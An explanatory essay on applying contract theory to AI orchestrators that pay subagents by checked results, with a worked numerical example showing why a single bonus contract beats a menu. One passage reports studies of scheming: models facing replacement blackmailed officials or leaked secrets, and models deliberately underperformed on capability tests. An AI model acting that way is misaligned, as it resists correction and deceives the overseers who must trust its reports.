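# Paying AI subagents by results when their reliability is hidden: what contracts can and cannot reveal

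## Background: hiring a subagent whose reliability is hidden

An orchestrator is an AI system that splits a job into tasks, assigns them to other AI systems (its subagents) and combines their results. If it also pays for the work, it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is how to pay someone who knows more about their own ability than the payer does and whose work the payer cannot watch. The standard answer, which economists have developed since the 1970s with employees and contractors in mind, is to tie pay to results. For a subagent, that means paying when its output passes a check.

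Such a payment can give a subagent a reason to work, but it is much less obvious that the orchestrator can use it to find out which subagents are reliable.

### What the orchestrator gets to see

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes a typical case. A lead agent reads the user's query, makes a plan and starts several subagents, usually three to five, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Shorter instructions worked badly. When the instruction was only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent cannot steer the subagents while they run. It waits for their findings, then decides whether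 to start more.

Subagents return little information by design. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a subagent typically returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages if it failed. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, passes the orchestrator the result without the reasoning behind it, so that the orchestrator's working memory does not fill up as tasks get harder. But Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator.

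The orchestrator may be able to check the result it receives. Software can sometimes do the checking. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), an orchestrator gave subagents pieces of a long proof in mathematical physics, and Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, accepted or rejected what they wrote. Free text is harder to check. To evaluate its research tool, Anthropic had a language model score the output against a rubric and give a pass or a fail. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes settling the check before any work starts. The orchestrator should keep splitting a task until every piece has a test, and passing the test should release the payment. Checks can be wrong, as when Lean accepted a theorem that was correct but narrower than the one Lu and colleagues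 wanted. For now, we assume that the check is right.

The orchestrator cannot see the subagent's chance of success or its effort. A single pass or fail reveals little about the chance of success. Effort, for an AI system, means computation: tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tool calls, second attempts, and the use of a larger model instead of a smaller one. More effort makes success more likely. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Effort also costs money, so whoever pays for it has a reason to economise. Model calls in the interactive sessions behind Lu and colleagues' proof library cost $20,206. When a subagent's work fails a check, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the subagent is weak and used a lot of computation or is strong and used little.

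### The economists' terms

The principal is the party that wants the work done and pays for it; the agent is the party that does it. Here the orchestrator is the principal, and the agent is the subagent or the firm that operates it. (Computer scientists call any AI system that acts on its own an agent, so an orchestrator is an agent in their sense and a principal in this one.)

An agent's type is everything relevant to the deal that the agent knows about itself and the principal does not. A subagent's type consists of its probability of success p and its cost of effort c. For example, a vendor may know from its logs that its coding agent fixes three bugs in ten, while an orchestrator that has read only the vendor's sales page does not.

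In adverse selection, the subagent's type is hidden before the contract is made, so a vendor whose agent succeeds on three tasks in ten can take an offer meant for one whose agent succeeds on nine. In moral hazard, effort is hidden afterwards, as when a vendor wins the task and quietly sends it to a smaller model. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) classifies incentive problems by this distinction and by who moves first. In both adverse selection and moral hazard, the uninformed party moves first, so here the orchestrator sets the terms and the subagent, which knows more, responds.

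An outcome-contingent payment depends only on the checked result, such as a fee due when a patch passes its tests. It is a remedy for moral hazard. Under a flat fee, the vendor receives the same amount however much computation it uses, so every token reduces its profit. A bonus for success can make the extra computation worthwhile. The argument so far does not show that the bonus also helps with adverse selection, and an orchestrator that hires an unknown subagent faces both problems.

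### The case for applying them to AI

Economists developed these concepts for people and firms. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the concepts also fit systems of AI agents whenever the subagents have information that the orchestrator lacks and goals that differ from the orchestrator's.

Rauba and colleagues give three sources of hidden information for the first condition. A subagent works in its own context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), so what it has read there is private to it. Its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, are out of reach or too hard to interpret. The orchestrator sees only selected parts of its reasoning, or none. Rauba and colleagues argue that a better-equipped orchestrator could not simply read everything, because its context window is finite too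 and models lose information in long texts. They add that if monitoring took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

That reply works for the orchestrator but less well for the company behind it. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, its engineers added full tracing of the agents' runs and could then diagnose the failures. When one company owns both the orchestrator and the subagent, information stays hidden only while finding it takes more effort than it is worth, but an outside vendor can refuse to let anyone inspect its subagent.

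The second condition is more contentious. Rauba and colleagues rely on research into scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. In simulated companies, models that learned they were about to be replaced sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. In economic terms, they treat a model that misbehaves now and conceals it as a case of moral hazard, and one that poses as trustworthy until someone deploys it as a case of adverse selection. They concede that these terms fit loosely in one important respect, because nobody has said clearly what would count as a contract between two language models.

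Tomašev and colleagues write that most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect that to change once agents act on behalf of many different owners. They also note that models in controlled settings have deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

Even if Rauba and colleagues are right about scheming, a conflict of goals does not make payment useful. A model trying to avoid replacement has a private interest, but a bonus for passed checks offers it nothing unless the bonus affects whether it gets replaced. Payment terms act on a party that values the payment and bears the cost of the work, so one has to identify that party before borrowing any theorem from economics. Rauba and colleagues include the design of contracts that make agents reveal their capabilities in their research agenda, but go no further than asking "What would such contracts or self-selection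 mechanisms look like?"

### Who is being paid

Three quite different arrangements go by the name of paying a subagent.

In the most common case, the same operator runs the orchestrator and the subagents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between AI agents, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the mainstream coding tools that support a main agent with subagents, and the research systems above are organized the same way. Nobody on the subagents' side keeps any money or has a separate interest in the deal. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996), an early attempt to apply contract theory to automated agents, says that incentives are generally not needed when one designer builds all the modules to serve a common goal. The contract net protocol, a 1980 scheme in which programs bid for tasks, could therefore rely on the bidders' own reports of their abilities.

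A subagent's reliability can be uncertain, but estimating it is a prediction problem. Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator learns from records of earlier runs which model to choose for each subtask, aiming to maximise the chance of success minus a weighted cost. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, this learning raised first-attempt success by about three percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%, without giving subagents any incentives. Developers can also set subagents' effort through instructions. Anthropic instructed its lead agent to use one subagent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison.

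In these systems, "contract" can also mean a set of limits on tokens, time and money together with success criteria, as in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026). Breaking a limit ends the run. The paper opens with a team of four agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A better bonus would not have helped, because none of the agents was shirking or lying.

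When an outside firm sells the subagent, however, the firm collects the payment, pays for the computation, and decides which model handles the task and how long it runs. The firm is the economic agent, so we can apply contract theory to it without taking a view on what, if anything, an AI model wants. The firm also has the means and motive to hide its type. Tomašev and colleagues note that with a proprietary model or a third-party service, the buyer commonly observes only the inputs and outputs.

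According to Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token or by subscription, and per-token charges rise with the computation used, whether or not the task gets done. But payment by results is becoming more common. Luis A. (2026), in *OpenAI cambia las reglas*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a scheme under which some large customers would pay only for work its agents complete correctly. Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot also charge by outcome, but Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, complains that each defines an outcome differently.

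The buyers in those schemes are companies, and there is less precedent for AI systems that do the hiring themselves. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, describes a blockchain network on which programs settle small payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) discusses auctions and other market rules for agents that trade with each other. The components exist, but an orchestrator that chooses among unfamiliar outside subagents and pays them by checked results is still closer to a proposal than to common practice.

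In the last arrangement, the model itself pursues the reward because someone trained or prompted it to. Kraus assumed this. Her agents are built to maximise a utility that rises with money, and the profits may go to their owners. Rauba and colleagues make nearly the same assumption in answering the objection that real actors are not rational. They argue that language-model agents are trained and deployed to optimise objective functions, so treating them as utility-maximisers is often more apt than treating people that way.

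Training rewards a model for certain outputs, and the finished model behaves accordingly. It does not follow that a model told in a prompt that success earns 30 credits will weigh those credits against the tokens it would have to use. Whether models respond to such offers is an empirical question, and none of the systems described above depends on the answer.

Contract theory therefore applies most directly to subagents from outside firms. It applies to reward-seeking models to the extent that they actually seek the reward, and it hardly applies to an operator's own subagents.

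### A running example

Take the simplest setting in which both problems arise. It comes from Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, whose own illustration is a firm that hires contractors. A task is worth 1 to the orchestrator if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the check is pass or fail. A subagent that makes an effort bears a cost c and succeeds with probability p. A subagent that makes no effort bears no cost and fails for certain. There are two types, and the numbers are purely illustrative:

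| Type | Success probability p | Cost of effort c | Expected gain p − c | Chance of meeting this type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

If the task is worth a dollar, the reliable type uses 27 cents of computation and the cheap type uses 3 cents. The reliable type is still a much better hire, even at nine times the cost.

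The orchestrator moves first and commits to its terms. The subagent, which knows its own type, accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, it decides whether to work. The orchestrator then sees the result of the check and pays what it promised. Both sides care only about expected money. The orchestrator knows the odds of 0.4 and 0.6 but not which type it is facing, and it has no past record to consult. The check is free and never wrong. All of these assumptions are open to doubt for AI subagents, including that a subagent knows its own p.

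Limited liability means that a subagent can be paid nothing but can never be made to pay. A vendor that fails a task may lose its fee, but it is not billed for the orchestrator's loss. Dütting and colleagues treat the rule as standard, partly because it excludes solutions that work in theory but that no real agent would sign. In the example, the payment after a failure must therefore be at least zero. We set it at exactly zero and call the payment after a success the bonus, b.

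The participation constraint requires that accepting a contract, and doing the work, leaves the subagent no worse off than refusing. Refusing earns zero, so the expected bonus must cover the cost of effort: p × b must be at least c. For the reliable type this means a bonus of at least 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3, and for the cheap type at least 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1. (The ratio c/p is the type's critical value.)

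Incentive compatibility requires that each type does best by choosing the contract and the effort meant for it. This can fail over effort. If the orchestrator offers the reliable type a bonus of 0.2, making the effort would earn it 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.09, so it does better to take the contract and make no effort. It can also fail over honesty, and this problem arises as soon as the orchestrator simply asks the subagent how reliable it is.

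Suppose the orchestrator promises a bonus of 0.3 to any subagent that declares itself reliable and 0.1 to any that declares itself cheap. If every subagent told the truth, the orchestrator would pay each type exactly its cost in expectation and keep the rest, 0.63 from a reliable subagent and 0.27 from a cheap one. Its average profit would be 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.414. This is the full-information profit, which the orchestrator would earn if it saw every subagent's type but still had to motivate effort.

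A cheap subagent earns 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.03 = 0 if it tells the truth and 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.06 if it claims to be reliable, so it will claim to be reliable. The 0.06 is an information rent, the amount a subagent earns above its cost because its type is hidden. A vendor collects such a rent whenever it sells an agent that succeeds three times in ten on terms that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten would need.

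So the orchestrator cannot rely on asking the subagent how reliable it is, and it cannot observe reliability directly. But it can choose how large a bonus to offer, whether to pay anything after a failure, and whether to offer several contracts and see which one the subagent picks. The question is how much these payment terms can reveal about the subagent's reliability.

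## One subagent and a pass-or-fail check: why a menu of contracts does not help

Asking a subagent how reliable it is fails because it loses nothing by giving a false answer. A menu of contracts makes the subagent's pay depend on its answer. The orchestrator could offer a choice between a large bonus and a smaller bonus with some money up front, and a subagent that expects to fail often should prefer the money up front. Insurers learn about their customers in a similar way when they offer both high-deductible and low-deductible policies.

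With one subagent and a pass-or-fail check, the orchestrator gains nothing by offering a menu of contracts. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, proved that its best offer is a single contract for every type of subagent, which pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure. They wanted to explain why real contracts are so simple. Buyers rarely use menus in procurement, for example, even though menus are central to procurement theory.

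### The model

As before, a success is worth 1 to the orchestrator and a failure is worth 0. A subagent of hidden type t chooses a hidden effort e, succeeds with probability p(t, e) and bears a cost c(t, e). The options for e may be just working or idling, as in the running example, or thousands of combinations of model, token budget and number of attempts.

Gottlieb and Moreira allow almost any private information about p and c. One subagent might do well on a small budget and gain nothing from a larger one, while another might be useless without a large budget. The types don't have to be ranked from worst to best, and there may be infinitely many of them. Gottlieb and Moreira do assume that each type has some effort level with zero cost, so a subagent can always accept a contract and idle.

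A contract now consists of a fixed payment s, which the subagent keeps whatever the result, and a bonus b, which it also receives if the task succeeds. The orchestrator could offer a list of such contracts, or question the subagent at length and then choose one for it. Under any such procedure, each type ends up with some contract and some effort. By the revelation principle, a standard result, the orchestrator could achieve the same outcome by asking the subagent for its type and promising each type the contract it would have ended up with. So it is enough to study menus that assign each type t one contract, s(t) and b(t), and one intended effort, e(t).

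A subagent of type t that does as intended expects to earn

U(t) = s(t) + p(t, e(t)) × b(t) − c(t, e(t)).

The menu must satisfy three constraints:

- Incentive compatibility: U(t) ≥ s(t′) + p(t, e) × b(t′) − c(t, e), for every type t′ that the subagent could claim to be and every effort e.
- Participation: U(t) ≥ 0.
- Limited liability: s(t) ≥ 0 and s(t) + b(t) ≥ 0.

An incentive-compatible menu must also deter a subagent from lying about its type and slacking at the same time.

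Subject to these constraints, the orchestrator maximises its expected profit, which is the average over all types of

p(t, e(t)) × (1 − b(t)) − s(t).

### The theorem

Gottlieb and Moreira prove (Theorem 1) that, under a condition they call multiplicative separability, there is a best mechanism that offers all types the same contract. Any other best mechanism gives both sides the same payoffs for almost every type. The condition means that all types agree on which of two contracts gives the stronger reason to work. It always holds when there are only two outcomes, because the contract with the larger bonus gives every type the stronger reason to work.

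Corollary 1 describes the contract for two outcomes. The fixed payment is zero, and the bonus is smaller than the value of a success.

An orchestrator also gains nothing by drawing the bonus by lot, or by recommending different efforts at random, to make lying less predictable. *Supplement to “Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard”* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) extends the theorem to these random mechanisms and shows that a single contract without a lottery is still best when the number of possible efforts is finite.

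### The proof

The idea is to take any menu, delete every contract except the one with the highest bonus, and show that the orchestrator's profit does not fall.

We can first set aside menus in which some contract pays a bonus b′ greater than 1, the value of a success. A subagent that succeeds with probability p could take that contract, keep its effort the same, and receive at least p × b′ on average, which is at least p. By incentive compatibility, the contract it chooses pays it at least as much. But its work is worth only p on average to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator makes no profit on any type and could do as well by offering nothing.

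Now suppose that all bonuses are at most 1. Let b\* be the highest bonus on the menu and s\* the fixed payment that goes with it. If we remove every other contract, every subagent still accepts, because it can idle at no cost and collect s\*, which is at least zero under limited liability.

Consider a subagent that used to choose some other contract, with fixed payment s and bonus b, and that succeeded with probability p. Hold its effort fixed for the moment. The contract with the highest bonus was available to it and it preferred its own, so

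s + p × b ≥ s\* + p × b\*.

The left side is what the orchestrator used to pay this subagent on average, and the right side is what it pays now. Removing the subagent's choice has either reduced its rent or left it unchanged.

The subagent will not necessarily keep its effort fixed, however. Say that under the new contract it moves to an effort with success probability q and cost d, where the old effort had probability p and cost c. It preferred the old effort when the bonus was b, and it prefers the new one now that the bonus is b\*:

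p × b − c ≥ q × b − d

q × b\* − d ≥ p × b\* − c

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs gives (q − p) × (b\* − b) ≥ 0. Since b\* is larger than b, q is at least p, so the subagent succeeds at least as often as before. Each extra success brings the orchestrator 1 and costs it b\*, so the change in effort raises its profit by (q − p) × (1 − b\*), which is zero or more.

The last step is to cut the fixed payment s\* to zero. The subagent receives this payment whether or not it works, so removing the payment changes nobody's effort and saves the orchestrator money.

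The argument works for each type separately, so a single contract can replace a menu no matter how common each type is. The orchestrator needs to know the probability of each type only to decide how large the bonus should be.

To guarantee that a best mechanism exists, Gottlieb and Moreira assume that every outcome has some positive probability whatever the subagent does. This does not hold in our running example, where a subagent that idles is certain to fail. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, proved the result without this assumption for finitely many types. They take the largest difference between pay for success and pay for failure on the menu, limit it to between zero and the value of a success, and offer that as the only bonus. They then make the same two comparisons, first with effort fixed and then with effort free to change.

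Their model assumes that all types share the same list of effort costs. Our two types do not, but a footnote shows how to get around this. We put all three costs (0, 0.03 and 0.27) on one list and assume that a reliable subagent that spends 0.03, or a cheap one that spends 0.27, does no better than if it had idled. Neither would choose to spend that amount, so the result carries over.

### The running example

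With a single contract, the orchestrator has only the size of the bonus to decide. Below 0.1, nobody works. From 0.1 up to 0.3, only the cheap type works, and the orchestrator should pay no more than it must. At a bonus of 0.1 its profit is 0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.162. From 0.3 upwards both types work, and at exactly 0.3 the profit is

0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.378.

(At this bonus, a reliable subagent earns the same whether it works or idles. Guruganesh and colleagues assume that agents resolve such ties in the principal's favour, and point out that a vanishingly small extra payment has nearly the same effect.)

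So the orchestrator should offer a bonus of 0.3. Its profit is then 0.036 below the full-information profit of 0.414. This shortfall is the information rent of 0.06 that a cheap subagent collects, times the 0.6 chance of meeting one. The reliable type earns no rent. The cheap type does, even though it is less reliable, because its critical value c/p is lower and so it needs a smaller bonus. The orchestrator should prefer a bonus of 0.1 only if reliable subagents make up less than about 9% of those it might meet.

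To see whether a menu can recover some of the missing 0.036, suppose the orchestrator keeps the bonus of 0.3 for the reliable type and designs a second contract for the cheap type, with a bonus of 0.1. It adds a fixed payment of 0.06 to the second contract to match what a cheap subagent could earn by posing as reliable. The cheap type then has no reason to take the reliable type's contract.

The reliable type, however, does better by taking the cheap type's contract and idling. On its own contract it only breaks even. If it took the cheap type's contract and worked, it would lose money (0.06 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.12), but if it idles, it keeps the fixed payment of 0.06. The orchestrator therefore loses 0.06 on each reliable subagent and makes 0.21 on each cheap one. It averages 0.102, less than it would earn by offering a bonus of 0.1 alone.

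Even if the reliable type had worked, the menu would have earned a profit of 0.378, the same as the single contract. A cheap subagent receives an average of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the single contract and 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09 under its own contract in the menu.

The orchestrator can fix the menu by raising the reliable type's bonus until working beats taking the fixed payment, but the higher bonus also tempts the cheap type, so the fixed payment has to rise too. If the cheap type's bonus stays at 0.1, both requirements are just met with a bonus of 0.4 for the reliable type and a fixed payment of 0.09 for the cheap one. Profit falls to 0.324. Bringing the two bonuses closer together costs less. For example, the orchestrator can offer a choice between a bonus of 0.32 alone and a fixed payment of 0.015 with a bonus of 0.28. Each type then strictly prefers the contract meant for it, and both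 types work.

| Offer | Reliable type | Cheap type | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus of 0.1 | Idles, earns 0 | Works, earns 0 | 0.162 |
| Bonus of 0.3 | Works, earns 0 | Works, earns 0.06 | 0.378 |
| Bonus of 0.3, or 0.06 plus a bonus of 0.1 | Takes the 0.06 and idles | Works, earns 0.06 | 0.102 |
| Bonus of 0.32, or 0.015 plus a bonus of 0.28 | Works, earns 0.018 | Works, earns 0.069 | 0.365 |
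| Types known in advance | Works, earns 0 | Works, earns 0 | 0.414 |

The fourth offer works as a screen, because the subagent's choice reveals exactly which type the orchestrator has hired. Gottlieb and Moreira prove that screening is not worth its cost, not that it is impossible. Here it lowers profit by about 0.013 per task, and the steps of their proof show where this loss comes from. Deleting the second contract raises profit from 0.365 to 0.367, because cheap subagents lose the option they prefer. With no fixed payment left to tempt the reliable type, the orchestrator can then lower the bonus to 0.3, which raises profit to 0.378.

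Learning a subagent's type costs the orchestrator a cent or so on a one-dollar task, but it can't use the knowledge within this deal because it has already committed to the terms. If it plans to use the knowledge later, for instance by giving further work only to subagents that chose the high bonus, the choice no longer reveals the type. A cheap subagent loses only 0.003 by picking the wrong contract, and the prospect of a second job would easily make up for that.

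A single contract can be the best option available and still perform badly. In the example the orchestrator keeps 91% of the full-information profit, but it can do much worse. Guruganesh and colleagues studied the case where all types face the same list of costs. They showed that with n levels of effort and T types, the best single bonus always secures a share of the total possible gain at least on the order of 1/(n log T), and they constructed pass-or-fail cases in which it secures no more than that. Menus do no better in those cases, so when there are many types, an orchestrator that cannot tell them apart may lose most of the gain whatever contracts it offers.

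### Where limited liability and risk neutrality come in

Under limited liability, no subagent leaves when the orchestrator deletes its preferred contract, because the remaining contract pays at least zero in every outcome and idling is free. If contracts could charge a subagent for failing, some type would be only just willing to accept its own contract and might refuse the one that remained. Gottlieb and Moreira explain that the principal would then have to weigh smaller rents against the loss of some agents. Their earlier paper, *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2011), studied two-outcome tasks without limited liability. In that setting, the best offer can contain two or three contracts, and under certain conditions it never contains more than three.

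The same step assumes that idling costs the subagent nothing. If it has a cost, limited liability no longer ensures that every type accepts, and Gottlieb and Moreira's supplement contains cases with two types and two outcomes in which offering each type a separate contract is best.

The comparison of rents depends on risk neutrality. When the orchestrator and subagent are both risk-neutral and effort stays fixed, they divide a fixed sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. A subagent offered several contracts will pick the one that costs the orchestrator most, and the orchestrator can only gain by removing the choice. A risk-averse subagent, however, might accept a lower average payment in return for a steadier one. That would save the orchestrator money, and removing the steadier contract would lose that saving.

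*The optimal contract under adverse selection in a moral-hazard model* (Thomas, 2016) analyses a two-outcome task with a risk-averse agent. Pooling can still occur there because a single bonus has to serve several purposes at once, and for some combinations of types the principal has no good way to vary it. The principal no longer uses pooling to limit rents.

Risk neutrality seems a fair approximation for subagents from outside firms. A vendor that handles thousands of small tasks a day has little at stake in any one of them. Gottlieb and Moreira name procurement and the regulation of large companies as settings where the assumption is reasonable. It fits less well for a lone developer whose agent takes on a few large jobs a month and who pays for the computation up front.

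### An earlier route to the same result

Before Gottlieb and Moreira, Ollier and Thomas (2013) found in *Ex post participation constraint in a principal–agent model* that separating the types is never optimal and that the principal should give them all the same bonus. In their model, the agent has private information before it signs, and its hidden effort affects the result. Instead of limited liability, they required that the agent should not regret having taken part once the result is known. The best constant bonus is below its efficient level.

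Their argument depends on what economists call countervailing incentives, where an agent has reasons both to exaggerate its ability and to play it down. In the failed menu above, a cheap subagent has a reason to pass for reliable, to get the higher bonus, and a reliable one has a reason to pass for cheap, to get the fixed payment. As Thomas later summarised the result, full pooling lets the principal reduce the total rent, including both the part due to private information and the part due to the protection against losses.

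Ollier and Thomas describe the agent's type by a single number, its efficiency, and they need conditions on costs and probabilities to make the agent's choice of effort mathematically well behaved. Gottlieb and Moreira avoid both restrictions by showing that, for any menu, some single contract does at least as well, so they don't need to solve for the best menu. Their result therefore extends to types that can't be ranked.

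The two papers belong to a larger group with similar findings. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) reviewed this work in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* and noted that the reasons for pooling vary. In some models, limits on payments leave too little room to tell types apart. In others, the bonuses that would best motivate each type run in the opposite direction to those that would keep the types honest. They add that much depends on which payments a contract can use and how strictly those payments are limited. The general lesson is therefore less secure than the theorem for two outcomes, which holds for any costs and probabilities that fit its assumptions.

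### What acceptance tells the orchestrator

Under the best contract, a subagent that cannot do the task at all can accept, do no work, fail and receive nothing, which is what it would have received by refusing. The orchestrator therefore learns nothing from its acceptance. In the running example, the chance that the subagent is reliable is 0.4 both before and after it accepts.

An incapable subagent often does better than break even. If it guesses at a question with four possible answers, it passes one time in four, so a bonus of 0.3 earns it 0.075 on average for no work. Under Gottlieb and Moreira's assumption that every outcome has positive probability, any positive bonus gives every type of subagent a reason to accept.

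A vendor's willingness to be paid only for results therefore does not show a buyer that the vendor is confident in its product. A vendor with a weak product may accept the same terms because it loses nothing by failing. The offer would be evidence of quality only if accepting the task cost the vendor something it could not earn back with a weak product.

Some vendors may have systems that always run in full, so accepting a task costs them c. Such a vendor accepts only if its critical value c/p is no higher than the bonus. Its acceptance therefore rules out a product that uses computation and never succeeds, but it does not single out reliable ones. At a bonus of 0.2, for example, the cheap type would accept and the reliable type would refuse.

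When subagents can idle, changing the bonus changes who works, even though everyone still accepts, so results can be misleading too. At a bonus of 0.1, reliable subagents accept and do nothing, so every success comes from a cheap one. An orchestrator that ranked subagents by their pass rates at that bonus would put the reliable ones last. At a bonus of 0.3, both types work, and a pass raises the chance that the subagent is reliable from 0.4 to about 0.67. That information comes from the check after the work is done, and the bonus contributes only by making the work worth doing.

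The contract pays nothing for failure, so the orchestrator loses no money to a subagent that cannot do the task, although it still loses time and is left with a failed task. A fixed payment would remove that protection. The screening menu in the table pays 0.015 to any subagent that chooses the second contract, even one that does not attempt the task. The orchestrator can budget for this when there are two known types, but in an open market where anyone can register new subagents at almost no cost, people could register them just to collect the payment.

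## When a menu of contracts can separate types

The single-contract result assumes that effort is hidden, the check has two outcomes, the task has a fixed size, idling is free and the subagent is risk-neutral. If one of these fails, a menu may earn the orchestrator more than a single bonus. Several of the menus below sort subagents by something other than reliability.

### Effort the orchestrator can see

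Gottlieb and Moreira give an example in which the best menu depends on whether effort is hidden. Type A succeeds with probability 2/3 if it works, at a cost of 1. Type B succeeds with probability 1/3 if it works, at a cost of 2/3. An idle agent very probably fails, and a success is valuable enough that the principal wants both types to work. If the principal can see whether the agent worked and pays only if it did, the best menu is a choice between 3/2 for a success and 2/3 regardless of the result.

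| | 3/2 for a success | Flat 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type A works | 2/3 × 3/2 − 1 = 0 | 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 |
| Type B works | 1/3 × 3/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 |

Each type breaks even on its own contract and would lose money on the other, so the principal learns the type and pays no information rent. If effort is hidden, the menu no longer separates the types, because both can take the flat payment and idle. The principal then has to offer a single bonus for success. If an idle agent always fails, getting both types to work takes a bonus of 2, which pays type A 4/3 on average for work that costs it 1.

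In the running example, the orchestrator would not gain from seeing whether a subagent worked. A reliable subagent must be paid at least 0.27 on average. A cheap one succeeds a third as often, so under limited liability any contract that pays the reliable type 0.27 on average pays the cheap type at least 0.09, for work that costs it 0.03. The cheap type therefore keeps its rent of 0.06, and the orchestrator's profit stays at 0.378. In Gottlieb and Moreira's example, the type that succeeds more often has the lower critical value for the bonus (3/2 against 2), whereas in the running example it has the higher one (0.3 against 0.1).

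A menu of contracts could separate the types if the orchestrator could see how much effort the subagent made. The orchestrator could then offer a bonus of $0.30 to a subagent that uses $0.27 of computation and a bonus of $0.10 to one that uses $0.03. A less reliable subagent would have to spend $0.27 to earn $0.09 on average, so it would not pose as reliable, and the orchestrator would earn the full-information profit of $0.414.

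Token counts and tool logs measure usage, but the vendor usually keeps these records. A token from a small model costs less to produce than one from a large model, and a model can write useless text to reach a target. A cheap subagent gains 6 cents by passing for reliable, so the menu works only if faking a record of 27 cents' worth of computation costs more than that.

A record is more trustworthy when someone other than the vendor keeps it. If a subagent calls the orchestrator's own database or test server, the orchestrator can count the calls itself. A cloud company that both sides trust could meter the model, if the vendor agrees to run it on that company's servers. The most complete logs come from subagents that the orchestrator's own operator runs, but the operator has little need for a contract with its own subagents.

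### Results of more than two kinds

Many checks return more than a pass or a fail. The single-contract theorem still applies to them if they satisfy multiplicative separability, the condition under which all types agree on which contract gives the stronger reason to work. Slightly rearranged, Gottlieb and Moreira's definition is that for any result x, any type t and any two efforts e and e′,

p(x | t, e) − p(x | t, e′) = [J(t, e) − J(t, e′)] × h(x).

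The left side is the change in the probability of result x when the subagent changes its effort. The term in brackets depends on the type and the efforts but not on the result, and h(x) depends only on the result. For example, suppose a patch can fail, work partly or work fully, and extra effort makes failure less likely. The condition holds if, for every type, one third of the probability removed from failure goes to working partly and two thirds to working fully. Types may still differ in how much their effort reduces the probability of failure.

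The condition fails when types are good at different things. The smallest version of Gottlieb and Moreira's example has two types and three results. Suppose a subagent reviewing code can find nothing useful, fix a security flaw or make the program faster. The cost of working is 1/2 for both types.

| Result | Idle | Security specialist works | Speed specialist works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
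| Security fix | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Faster program | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The best menu has two contracts, one paying 2 for a security fix and the other paying 2 for a faster program. A specialist that picks the contract for its specialty and works earns 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 = 1/2 on average. Idling on either contract would earn it the same, since luck brings the paid result one time in four, and working on the wrong contract would earn it nothing. It therefore has no reason to deviate. A single contract that gets both types to work has to pay 2 for either result, which raises the principal's average payment from 1 to 1.5. In the general version, with N results and N − 1 types, each type receives 2 for its own result and nothing for the others.

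An orchestrator can often meet this condition, since a test suite shows which tests passed and a rubric can score several qualities separately. It also has to want both kinds of result, because a menu is no use if only the security fix is worth paying for. A subagent's choice of contract reveals what it is good at, which helps in assigning tasks but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Grading results more finely may achieve little by itself. Gottlieb and Moreira show that with finitely many types and effort levels, a single contract generally remains best if the probabilities are close to multiplicatively separable. With two effort levels, a single contract also remains best if better types gain more from effort at no greater cost, and if pay never falls as the result improves and never rises by more than the improvement is worth. This second result doesn't apply to the running example,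 because the reliable type there has the higher cost.

### Subagents that choose their output

In the models so far, a subagent chooses from a list of efforts, each with fixed odds of producing each output. In some recent work, the agent can instead choose any probability distribution over outputs, at a cost that depends on the distribution. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) shows that the principal can then tell types apart by choosing which outputs to pay for at all, as well as how steeply pay rises with output.

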